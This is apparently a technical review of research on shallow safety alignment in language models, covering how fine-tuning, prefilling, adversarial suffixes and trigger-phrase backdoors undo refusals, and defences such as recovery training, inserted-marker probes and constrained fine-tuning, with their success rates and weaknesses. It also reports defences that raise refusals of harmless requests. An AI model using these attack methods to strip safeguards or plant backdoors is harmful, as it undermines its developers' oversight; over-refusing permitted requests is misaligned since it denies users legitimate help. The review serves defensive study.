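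Gradient size can't fully explain the damage, because a gradient also has a direction. Random Alpaca answers also begin without a polite preamble, yet they did far less damage than the same answers with a number in front. The score used by He and colleagues mostly measures direction, because they scaled their gradients, while Qi and colleagues plotted only size. The estimate in the first-order formula depends on both, and none of these studies has separated them at each token position. A test could compare harmless examples whose gradients at the opening are equally large but differ in whether they point towards harmful answers.

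### Later tests and newer models

Guan and colleagues also independently tested He and colleagues' method, using HEx-PHI and a GPT-4 judge in place of AdvBench and GPT-3.5. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama-2-7B's average harmfulness score was 3.52 after fine-tuning on the selected Alpaca examples, compared with 1.13 for random examples and 3.55 for openly harmful ones. On Dolly, the scores were 3.40 for selected examples and 1.21 for random ones. The method's effect is therefore not limited to AdvBench, where a model that writes lists might score high because many of the requests ask for instructions or tutorials.

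Guan and colleagues criticized the dependence on anchors. They instead searched for outliers, harmless examples that would change the model unusually strongly in any direction. This did about as much damage, at 3.47 on Alpaca and 3.71 on Dolly, which gives some support to Qi and colleagues' idea that strong updates harm safety whatever the data are about. Guan and colleagues also objected that no one would deploy a model fine-tuned on 100 examples. A general test of ability supports this, since the model's score fell from 5.40 to 4.06 after the selected Alpaca examples and to 3.61 after random ones. But they also found that the damage can survive further training on ordinary data, and that a small share of outliers in a larger dataset is enough to raise harmfulness. Lower learning rates reduced the harm.

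The same examples have weakened safety much less in newer models. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on the Alpaca top 100 and scored the answers to AdvBench requests from 1 to 5. The averages were 1.20, 1.59 and 1.04, compared with 1.04, 1.13 and 1.00 after ordinary Alpaca data. An average of 1.59 means that at most 15% of the answers could have scored 5. For Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues had reported 57.0%. Better safety training between the two releases or a gentler fine-tuning procedure could explain the difference. Testing both models with both procedures would help separate these explanations.

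Wang and colleagues argue instead that the danger of a harmless example depends on how much it requires the model to change its behaviour. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests because the wording sounds suspicious, and training a model to answer these requests can make it answer harmful ones too. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, such examples weakened safety far more than the ones He and colleagues selected, though less than harmful data did. The more the model initially tended to refuse, the greater the damage. The effect largely disappeared when the model could recognise the training requests by some superficial feature, presumably because it could learn to answer those requests and keep refusing others.

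A cautious model refuses harmless requests such as a pharmacist's questions about lethal doses or a security team's questions about malware. On this account, a company that fine-tunes the model to answer them would be training away refusals without any bad intent.

It doesn't explain the original lists, however. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 2% of the Alpaca top 100 before fine-tuning, so there was almost no refusal to train away, and Llama-2 presumably didn't refuse to give tips for saving money either. Yet those examples broke Llama-2's safety in two independent studies. Harmless data can probably weaken safety in at least two ways, both of which stop the model from starting with "I cannot". It can change how answers open, whatever the request, and this effect seems to depend heavily on the training settings. It can also teach the model to answer particular requests that it would have refused.

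In a third proposal, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that routes harmful requests to a refusal. On this view, safety is easy to lose because the mechanism is fragile, and easy to restore because the rest of what the model learned remains. This would fit the earlier finding that a model's internal state can separate harmful from harmless text while its next-token probabilities hardly do.

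Fine-tuning providers that search training data for harmful content will miss these examples. Guan and colleagues found that two commercial content filters flagged far fewer of their selected examples than of a harmful set. They also found that adding as few as five safety examples to the training data consistently reduced the harm, and that explicit refusals worked better than neutral answers. Several groups have instead followed He and colleagues in scoring the training examples. *DataShield* (2026) measures how far each example shifts the model along an internal direction linked with compliance, and removes the worst ones before training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) gives each example its own risk score. These filters could have the same problem as the representation method had on GSM8K, where a plausible score ranked the examples backwards. Wang and colleagues also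 say they know of no way to measure in advance whether a model will learn an exception for a given dataset or lose its refusals more widely.

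## Does training a model to recover from a harmful start make it safer?

Training a model to recover from a harmful start makes it safer, mainly against attacks that get a harmful answer started. Qi and colleagues trained aligned Llama-2-7B on harmful answers that break off and turn into refusals, and prefilling then almost stopped working. But adversarial suffixes still succeeded on nearly one request in five, and after further training on harmful data, the model answered more than half of the harmful test requests.

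### How recovery training works

A *safety recovery example* joins three texts: a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a complete refusal $r$. The result reads like a set of instructions that stops partway through step one and carries on with "I cannot fulfill your request". Training raises the probability of the refusal after that broken-off start, while a set of ordinary examples keeps the model useful. Both parts go into one objective:

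$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r)\sim D_H,\;k\sim P_k}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim D_B}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

- $D_H$ is the safety data, 256 triplets of request, harmful answer and refusal. Most of the requests come from a collection that people wrote to test language models for harmful behaviour. Aligned Llama-2-7B wrote the refusals, and a copy of it that had lost its safety training wrote the harmful answers.
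- $P_k$ determines where the harmful answer stops. Half the time $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise $k$ is a whole number from 1 to 100, all equally likely.
- $D_B$ is a set of ordinary Alpaca instructions $x'$ with answers $y'$ from the original aligned model, so this term trains the model to go on answering harmless requests as it did before.
- $\alpha$ is the weight on safety, set to 0.2. In practice, each batch had 16 safety examples and 64 ordinary ones.

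The model receives the harmful text $h_{\le k}$ as input, and the loss covers only the refusal tokens, so training never rewards the model for writing that text.

Most of the loss probably comes from the refusal's first token, where the model switches away from the harmful text. If, after twenty harmful tokens, the model gave that first token a probability of 0.001 and each of the next 49 a probability of 0.9 (invented numbers), the first token would add 6.9 to the loss and the other 49 would add 5.2 in total. So recovery training also pushes hardest on a single token, but that token's position varies between examples.

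The recovery training used very little safety data. Ten passes over 256 triplets gave 160 training steps and 2,560 safety examples. Half of those had $k=0$, so each depth from 1 to 100 appeared only about 13 times.

After this training, the model diverged from its base model much more at the later tokens of harmful answers than before. Qi and colleagues then tested it against attacks.

### The attacks after recovery training

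These are the attack success rates before and after the training:

| Attack | Original | Recovery-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
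| Sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

With five tokens prefilled, harmful answers fell from about 139 of the 330 requests to about 9. The model hadn't just memorised its training examples, because none of the 256 training requests appear in the test sets, and a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the test answers, while Llama-2 wrote the training ones. Qi and colleagues left the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) empty in this test because that generally makes prefilling more successful.

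The improvement against unusual sampling settings is more impressive, since the training data contained nothing like that attack. The attack tries many values of temperature, top-p and top-k on each request and keeps the most harmful answer, so a model has to respond safely every time. It isn't clear why the attack still succeeded on 11.3% of HEx-PHI requests, compared with 1.0% on MaliciousInstruct. HEx-PHI includes categories that a model may not treat as harmful, such as tailored financial advice and political campaigning. A breakdown by category would show whether the remaining successes fall in those categories.

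Adversarial suffixes remained the most effective attack on the recovery-trained model. They succeeded in 18.4% of cases, while prefilled openings led to harm in at most 4.5%. This is further evidence that suffixes do more than produce a compliant opening. They probably also make the model less likely to switch to refusing later in the answer, but the comparison doesn't prove this because the openings differed between the two tests.

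### Were the attacks adapted to the defence?

Recovery training makes a model safer, but only partly. Qi and colleagues searched for new suffixes on each model, including the recovery-trained one, rather than reusing suffixes from the original. Each search ran for 500 steps on 50 harmful requests. Because the search sometimes fails, they ran it ten times per model and reported the average of the three most successful runs. This is a fairly strict way to test a defence.

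However, the search still targeted a compliant opening, which recovery training makes less useful to an attacker. An adapted attack would target something the defence doesn't already counter. The prefilling test also stopped at 40 tokens, well within the 1 to 100 tokens the model had trained on. It didn't cover harmful text that begins in the middle of an answer, which the study of autoregressive consistency later used to get past this kind of training. Qi and colleagues describe the method as an initial step that future adaptive attacks may defeat.

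### What it cost in usefulness

The clearest loss was on AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, a small drop but probably a real one, since the standard deviation across runs was only 0.3 to 0.4 points. General knowledge (MMLU) went from 46.3% to 46.6%, mixed reasoning (BBH) from 38.3% to 39.6%, and school mathematics (GSM8K) from 25.5% to 25.2%. Scores on harder mathematics and on programming also barely changed, but the original model got only 3.6% and 11.7% on those tests, so its scores had little room to fall.

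Training a model to break off and refuse could also make it refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, but none of these six tests measures that. *Any-Depth Alignment* measured it for recovery-trained versions of two models. Refusals of harmless requests rose on Llama-2-7B but not on Gemma-2-9B, which refused 14.0% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of safe prompts with alarming words in them, before recovery training and 12.8% after.

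### Further training on the recovered model

Meta has not published the data and procedure it used to align Llama-2, so in the original experiment Qi and colleagues could only train the already aligned model a little further, which they call inherently sub-optimal. They hoped to include recovery examples from the start of alignment once they had a comparable pipeline. The experiment also covered only one small model, although later studies have applied the method to Gemma-2-9B.

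Its protection against further fine-tuning depends a great deal on the data. The table shows success rates on HEx-PHI after the same fine-tuning of both models:

| Fine-tuning data | Original | Recovery-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9% | 80.0% |
| Samsum (chat summaries) | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.8% |
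| GSM8K | 3.3% | 0.9% |

In the backdoor attack, the training data contain harmful answers only for requests with a secret phrase added, so the model keeps refusing until someone uses the phrase. Recovery training helped least against this attack. Recovery training reduced the success rate of the harmful-examples attack by 38% and of the identity-shifting attack by 32%, but the model still answered more than half of the requests. An attacker with the weights could presumably also keep training the model.

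Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety far less in the recovery-trained model than in the original, and the recovery-trained model learned the new tasks just as well. But these tests used harmful requests with nothing prefilled, so they show only that the model still opens with a refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested the recovery behaviour itself by fine-tuning a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B on Alpaca and prefilling 100 harmful tokens. After only 50 training steps, the refusal rate had fallen from 90% to 10%.

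The two results are consistent if harmless fine-tuning first removes the model's ability to recover from a harmful start and leaves its usual refusals in place. This is a guess, because the models and data differ. Fine-tuning one model on harmless data, then testing it with and without prefilling, would settle the question. If the guess is right, a company that relies on recovery training but tests only direct requests would not notice that the model had lost the ability to recover.

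### Asking again in the middle of an answer

*Any-Depth Alignment*, an October 2025 paper by researchers at ByteDance, the University of Chicago, the University of Illinois and MIT, instead leaves the model's weights unchanged. The method uses the *chat template*, the fixed format that separates a user's message from the model's answer. A few special tokens mark the start of the assistant's turn, and in safety training the refusal nearly always comes right after them.

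A program can insert those tokens again in the middle of an answer. The model then treats everything written so far as an earlier turn and begins a new answer. Shallow alignment works well only at the start of an answer, so the method makes use of it by creating a new start.

One of the two versions, which the researchers call rethinking, needs no training. At regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, the program copies the answer so far, adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If a refusal appears, the program shows it to the user and stops. If not, it discards the copy and the model continues the original answer.

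The other version doesn't wait for the model to write anything. It reads the model's hidden state $s$ at one of the inserted tokens and computes

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w\cdot s + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the weights $w$ and $b$ come from training on labelled examples. Researchers call a simple classifier like this a *linear probe*. They trained it on about 30,000 conversations, a third of them harmful, cut each answer to 500 tokens and took a reading every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 training examples. On new examples, the probe was right more than 99.5% of the time. A plain line break in place of the marker gave a weaker signal, as the answer's ordinary tokens did. In one harmful example, internal features linked to refusal stayed close to zero through the harmful text and rose sharply at the inserted marker.

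### Harmful starts of 500 tokens and more

To test whether models could recover far into a harmful answer, the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and used it to generate answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens. They then prefilled the tested models' responses with between a few dozen and 2,500 tokens of these answers. For models without a separate check, they searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases.

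The table shows Gemma-2-9B after 500 harmful tokens on HEx-PHI requests, and the rate of false alarms on the harmless prompts of XSTest:

| Method | Refused after 500 harmful tokens | Refused or flagged harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47.0% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model if its answer was harmful | 95.0% | 20.6% |
| Granite Guardian, a separate safety model | 95.6% | 8.6% |
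| Inserted marker, rethinking | 79.2% | 6.2% |
| Inserted marker, probe | 99.7% | 0.4% |

In the last column, Gemma alone refuses 14.0% of these harmless prompts, but the same model with the probe shows 0.4%. The figures for the checks must therefore count only the false alarms that each check adds, so a user would still get the model's own refusals.

*Any-Depth Alignment* treats the 47% refusal rate at 500 tokens as a failure of recovery training, arguing that the training only moves the breaking point further into the answer and starts an arms race over depth. That fits the trend, since refusal rates across models fell steadily as the harmful text got longer. But the Princeton recipe includes no harmful starts longer than 100 tokens, so refusing about half the time at 500 tokens means that recovery extends well beyond the lengths used in training. Longer examples might extend it further,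 which would be easy to test.

The evidence from attacks on the prompt is worse for recovery training. On Gemma-2-9B, an attack called AutoDAN, which searches for readable prompts that get a model to comply, succeeded 94% of the time against the recovery-trained model and 92% against the original. The test had 50 requests, so the results differed by one request and the training didn't help. It did help on Llama-2. The probe reduced the average success rate of four prompt attacks on Gemma-2 from above 50% to 2%.

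The probe's near-perfect scores may be partly due to it recognising one model's style as well as harm. The harmful answers used to train it and the harmful text in the prefilling test both came from a GPT model fine-tuned to comply. The results on prompt attacks are evidence against this explanation, because in those tests the attacked model wrote its own answers. A better test would use both harmful and harmless text from each of several unrelated models.

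It's also unclear whether the probe brings out safety training, as the researchers believe, or just a general ability to recognise harmful text. The probe stayed near 100% on a distilled DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse even after the marker. Running the probe on base models, before any safety training, would help distinguish these explanations. The answer may not matter much to someone who only wants to stop harmful output.

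The protection also depends on who runs the model. A company could practically run the check on its own servers, because each check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is, while a separate safety model needs nearly half a second for an answer of 10,000 tokens. A few harmful tokens may reach the user before the check stops the answer. With an open-weight model, an attacker can leave the check out. But the effects of recovery training are stored in the weights, though further training can remove them.

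### Putting a decision before the answer

In *ShallowDefend* (October 2026), researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Davis, abandon the goal of deepening alignment. They argue that if a few early tokens decide how the rest of an answer goes, the model should use those tokens to make an explicit decision. They train it to write an assessment of what the user wants, then a one-word decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply.

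They built the method for attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages, each of which looks innocent. The training conversations grow out of requests whose nature is known in advance, so a program can check the decision without a judge:

$$R = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the decision matches the conversation's known nature and the reply isn't empty}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

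Without the condition on the reply, a model could earn the reward by writing only "refuse". Only the last turn earns a reward, because that's where the attacker makes the actual request. In another version, a separate classifier scores the reply, and the model has a third option, to steer the user towards something safe.

Training with the rule-based reward raised the average share of safe replies across five sets of multi-turn attacks from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Results were weakest on attacks written by people, where the Llama model reached only 58.5%, up from 38.0%. Asking the Llama model for the three-part format without training gave an average of 66.3%, so most of its gain came from the training.

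Further experiments show how much the decision affects safety. When the researchers removed the decision and kept the assessment, safety fell on every test, and against human-written attacks it fell below that of the undefended model. When they forced the decision to "refuse", the reply was safe in every case, even before training. The model also became safer when they trained only the tokens up to the decision and not the reply. The forced refusal resembles the Princeton group's experiment in which a base model's reply began with "I apologize, but I cannot".

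The defence also makes models refuse too much. On XSB, another set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Qwen3-8B's refusal rate rose from 15.6% to 56.8%, and Llama's from 30.0% to 54.4%. The researchers call the loss of helpfulness modest, which is hard to reconcile with refusing more than half of such requests. Scores for general ability hardly changed, but those tests bypass the chat format in which the model either refuses or complies, so they don't measure how the defence affects ordinary use.

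The main results compare the defence with six rival methods, but not with training on recovery examples or with the inserted marker. All five safety tests are multi-turn conversations. The researchers replayed fixed attack scripts against each model, so nobody adapted the attacks to the defence. They acknowledge this as an open limitation.

This design might be especially vulnerable to someone who can write the start of the answer. Overwriting the decision could make replies safer or less safe, although training made them harder to shift. The design seems to have moved the single weak point of shallow alignment from a refusal prefix to a decision, although the researchers say it removes that weak point. A model could be trained both ways, so that it decides early but can still turn back if the decision was wrong or someone else wrote it.

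### Do developers use recovery training?

It is hard to tell from the outside. *Any-Depth Alignment* calls Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 "deeply-aligned", but this is the paper's label, not Anthropic's description of how it trained the model. In the paper's test, the model's refusal rate fell below 25% after 100 harmful tokens. With the inserted marker, the rate was back above 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens.

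A model that recovers from a harmful start could have learned to do so from recovery examples, from reinforcement learning on conversations that had already gone wrong, or from some other training. A hosted model may also have a separate filter on its output. It isn't possible to tell from a refusal rate which of these is responsible. Developers could answer this by describing the training in their system cards. They are also the ones who could run the experiment that Qi and colleagues couldn't, which is to include recovery examples in the safety data from the start.

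## Does holding the first tokens in place keep a fine-tuned model safe?

Even after recovery training, Llama-2 was still vulnerable to anyone who could fine-tune it on harmful data. Qi and colleagues designed a second remedy for this, which changes the fine-tuning loss so that training can barely alter the first few tokens of the model's answers. Fine-tuning attacks change those tokens most, so keeping them nearly the same should preserve safety. If it does, that also supports the first-token explanation.

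Holding the first tokens in place protected models well against fine-tuning on harmful data in Princeton's tests. When the data was harmless, starting training more gently worked nearly as well by itself. In later tests on newer models, many backdoor attacks still succeeded despite the constraint on the first tokens.

### The constrained loss

*Constrained fine-tuning* trains on the user's data in the ordinary way, but pushes less hard on a token the further its probability has risen above the aligned model's:

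$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\ln r_t\right)\right],\qquad r_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $D$ is the user's data, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $r_t$ is the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability under the aligned model. The setting $\beta_t$ can differ from one position to the next. The gradient for each token is the ordinary one multiplied by a weight:

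$$w_t = 2\,\sigma(-\beta_t\ln r_t)=\frac{2}{1+r_t^{\beta_t}}$$

Suppose the aligned model gives a token a probability of 0.01. The table shows the weight as training raises that probability:

| Probability now | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.0008 |

With $\beta = 2$, training has almost stopped pushing the token's probability up by the time it reaches 0.10, while with $\beta = 0.1$ the push is still nearly as strong as in ordinary fine-tuning. The constraint matters only for tokens that the aligned model considers unlikely, since a token that starts at 0.9 can rise by at most a ninth of its value.

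Qi and colleagues prove that the loss becomes the ordinary one plus a constant as $\beta$ approaches zero, and approaches $2\max\{-\ln r_t, 0\}$ as $\beta$ grows. This second loss is zero once the model gives the token at least the probability that the aligned model gave it. They also prove that it reaches its minimum only when the two models agree exactly, but the proof assumes that every token in the vocabulary sometimes appears at that position in the data, which is far from true of a hundred harmful examples.

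The loss slows the rise in probability of harmful openings that appear in the training data, but its weight is never negative, so training never lowers that probability, however far it has risen. In a simplified model where each step raises a token's log-probability in proportion to the weight, a tenfold rise in probability at $\beta = 2$ takes about 11 times as much training as usual, and a hundredfold rise takes about 540 times as much.

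The main experiments used $\beta = 0.5$ for the first token, 2 for tokens two to five, and 0.1 for the rest. This constrains the first token rather loosely, since in the same simplified model, raising a token's probability a hundredfold at that position takes only about 2.5 times as much training as usual. The looser constraint may help with ordinary tasks, whose answers often need to start differently from the aligned model's.

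The constraint has no effect at the start of fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model is still identical to the original and every weight is 1. Six ordinary fine-tuning steps were enough to undo Llama-2's safety training, so Qi and colleagues added a ten-step learning-rate warm-up, which mattered a great deal.

### Where the loss comes from

The loss follows from treating fine-tuning as a reinforcement learning problem in which each token is an action. The model earns a reward for doing the user's task and pays a penalty for moving away from the aligned model:

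$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\sum_t\Big[A_t-\beta_t\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{aligned}}\big)\Big]$$

$A_t$ is the expected gain in reward from letting the fine-tuned model choose token $t$. The derivation then has three steps.

1. Let $V(z)$ be the expected reward after choosing token $z$. The best model $\pi^*$ multiplies the aligned model's probability for each token by $e^{V(z)/\beta_t}$ and rescales. This can be solved for the reward: $V(z)=\beta_t\ln\frac{\pi^*(z)}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(z)}$ plus a constant.
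2. The user's data contain no scores, only examples. Qi and colleagues assume that the user's token $y_t$ is better than a typical choice by the aligned model, with probability $\sigma\big(V(y_t)-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{aligned}}}V(z)\big)$. Substituting for $V$ gives
$$\sigma\Big(\beta_t\ln\tfrac{\pi^*(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)}+\beta_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{aligned}}\,\|\,\pi^*)\Big)$$
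3. The divergence is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound. Putting the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, taking the logarithm and scaling by $2/\beta_t$ gives the constrained loss. The scaling makes the first gradient equal to the ordinary one.

(The paper writes the divergence in step 2 with the two models swapped. Neither version can be negative, so the result stands.)

Step 2 assumes that the user's data are at least as good as what the aligned model would have written. This is reasonable when a company teaches a model to write database queries, but false when someone uploads harmful answers. In that case, all the protection has to come from the penalty.

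### What it did for Llama-2 and Gemma

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned aligned Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the ordinary loss and with the constrained one, then gave them the HEx-PHI requests. These are the attack success rates:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
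| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Backdoor, without trigger | 7.6% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Samsum (chat summaries) | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

With the constrained loss, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to about 15 of the 330 requests (5%) after training on harmful examples, compared with 293 (89%) without it. Recovery training alone had reduced that rate only to 55.2%. Applying the constrained loss to the recovery-trained model didn't consistently help. The rate of harmful answers after identity shifting fell to 3.0%, but the rate after the backdoor attack was 12.7%, slightly higher than with the constrained loss alone.

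The Gemma results don't show whether holding the first tokens in place protects safety when the training data is harmless, because ordinary fine-tuning on the three harmless tasks barely affected Gemma's safety. This may be because Gemma's learning rate was a quarter of Llama-2's.

The models still learned the harmless tasks. Llama-2 scored 50.1% on Samsum with the constrained loss and 51.7% with the ordinary one. On SQL Create Context, the scores were 98.5% and 99.1%, respectively. Both scores measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, so a slightly different opening has little effect on them.

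On GSM8K, ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama-2's accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7%. Constrained fine-tuning raised it to 37.4%, a gain about a quarter smaller. Gemma did as well with the constraint (63.6%) as without it (63.3%).

Like the tests of the recovery-trained model, these used plain requests, so they don't show whether a constrained model would still refuse once an answer had started badly. Because the constraint is weak after the fifth token, fine-tuning can change the rest of the answer almost freely.

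### Are the early tokens what matters?

Qi and colleagues repeated the Llama-2 experiments with the same $\beta$ at every position. The first three rows give attack success rates, and the last gives accuracy on the mathematics task:

| | Strong on first five | 0.1 everywhere | 0.5 everywhere | 2 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 4.6% | 86.2% | 7.2% | 0.5% |
| Identity shifting | 8.1% | 41.6% | 17.1% | 3.4% |
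| Backdoor, with trigger | 10.9% | 74.4% | 24.3% | 1.4% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 37.4% | 39.4% | 34.8% | 2.1% |

The first two columns differ only in the first five tokens, so the stronger hold on those tokens must have caused the drop from 86.2% to 4.6%. The first and third columns use the same setting for the first token, but the first column then holds four tokens tightly while the third holds every token moderately. Holding the four tokens tightly protected the model better and reduced accuracy less.

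No run held a different group of tokens while leaving the first five free, though. If position is what matters, tightly holding only tokens six to ten should protect the model much less. The later tokens do seem to matter somewhat, since holding every token tightly cut the backdoor's success rate from 10.9% to 1.4%.

That setting also lowered the model's accuracy in mathematics to 2.1%, compared with 25.5% before any fine-tuning. This is odd for a method meant to keep a model close to its original state. One possible reason is that the loss only slows the rise in probability of the tokens in the fine-tuning data and doesn't restore the old behaviour. The model may have ended up halfway between its old way of solving problems and the new one, and done worse than it would with either.

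The warm-up complicates the results further. The main comparison gives warm-up to the constrained loss but not to the ordinary one. An appendix separates the two, with these attack success rates for Llama-2:

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary | Ordinary, warm-up | Constrained | Constrained, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
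| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that the safety improvement comes mostly from the constrained loss. That is true for harmful examples and the backdoor. Neither part did much alone against identity shifting, but the combination worked.

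The conclusion doesn't hold for harmless data. The constrained loss without warm-up did not help on Samsum, and adding it to warm-up lowered each of the three rates by less than one percentage point, or at most three requests out of 330. Warm-up alone also left GSM8K accuracy at 41.6%. A company worried only about accidental damage would do better to use warm-up with the ordinary loss.

Qi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Peng and others that may explain why small steps at the start of fine-tuning help. The study found that a model's safety behaviour stays fairly stable under small changes to its weights but collapses once the changes pass a threshold.

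### Who can use it

The constrained loss protects a model only if whoever wants it protected controls the training, as the provider of a commercial fine-tuning service does. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defences, describes how these services usually work. The provider aligns a model once and hosts it, customers upload their own data, and the provider briefly fine-tunes the model on that data without repeating the expensive safety training. The provider runs the fine-tuning, so it can choose any loss it likes. Qi and colleagues had services such as OpenAI's fine-tuning interface in mind.

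Someone who publishes a model's weights can't control how others fine-tune it, so an attacker can train with the ordinary loss. Publishers need a safeguard that still works after the weights are changed.

The constrained loss adds little work for a provider. It needs no safety examples, judge or filter on the customer's data. It does need the aligned model's probability for each training token, but the provider can compute these probabilities once, before training.

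The loss is one of several defences for fine-tuning services. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) sorts them by whether they act during alignment, during the customer's fine-tuning, or afterwards. Only the last two kinds can be applied directly to a model that is already aligned. A provider could mix safety examples into the customer's data, filter out risky examples, or repair the model after training, for example by removing the weights most associated with harmful behaviour.

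### How it compares with other defences

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, tested the constrained loss on five newer models with three to eight billion weights, and compared it with three other defences and a method of their own. Their method penalises the model for diverging from a reference model. The strength of the penalty varies by training batch, whereas Qi and colleagues vary theirs by token position. Either a linear probe or a separate judge model scores how risky each batch is, and a higher score makes the penalty count for more and the customer's data for less.

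In the main test they trained each model for 20 passes on 300 harmful examples from HEx-PHI. In another, they planted a backdoor with 150 refusals and 150 harmful answers to requests containing a trigger phrase. These are the attack success rates on HEx-PHI requests, with the trigger present in the backdoor columns:

| Model | Harmful data: ordinary | Constrained | Adaptive | Backdoor: ordinary | Constrained | Adaptive |
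|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 97.3% | 5.3% | 1.7% | 10.0% | 9.3% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 4.3% | 3.7% | 91.7% | 21.0% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 94.7% | 42.3% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.9% | 13.7% | 5.7% | 93.3% | 46.0% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96.9% | 14.0% | 9.1% | 90.3% | 44.3% | 18.0% |

Against harmful data, the constrained loss did far better than the three other published defences. Vaccine, which strengthens a model during alignment, still left attack success rates of 86% to 89%. Lisa, which alternates between the customer's data and safety data, left 63% to 69%, and Antidote, which removes harmful weights afterwards, left 59% to 64%. Goel and colleagues write that the constrained loss "still allows significant safety degradation", which is hard to reconcile with the drop in attack success from 97% to 4% on Llama-3.1-8B. Because they were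 promoting a rival method, the constrained loss's good results in their own tests are more credible.

The training examples and the test requests both came from HEx-PHI, so many requests probably appeared in both. But the methods also ranked in the same order when scores were averaged across five collections of harmful requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean harmfulness score was 0.629 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.089 with the constrained loss and 0.065 with the adaptive method.

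The constrained loss did much worse against backdoor attacks. The trigger still worked on 21% to 46% of requests, except on Phi-3.5-mini, where the attack failed to implant a backdoor. The constrained version of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful answers to 2.0% of requests without the trigger and 44.3% with it, so a provider that tested it only on harmful requests without the trigger would have thought it safe.

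Identity shifting was a weak attack in these tests, with a success rate of at most 22.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the constrained loss hardly helped Qwen2.5-7B, lowering the rate only to 20.2%. Qi and colleagues chose their settings on older models, and a provider would probably need to tune them for each new model.

The adaptive method depends on its risk score. A judge would probably rate the harmless lists that damaged Llama-2 as low-risk, so the penalty would be weak when a strong one was needed. Constraining tokens by position doesn't require recognising dangerous data.

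Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, point out a different weakness: many existing defences limit the average drop in safety over a set of examples, which can stay small even when a few examples fail badly. If 95 out of 100 refusals remain as likely as before and the other five become about 8,000 times less likely, the average rise in loss is only 0.45.

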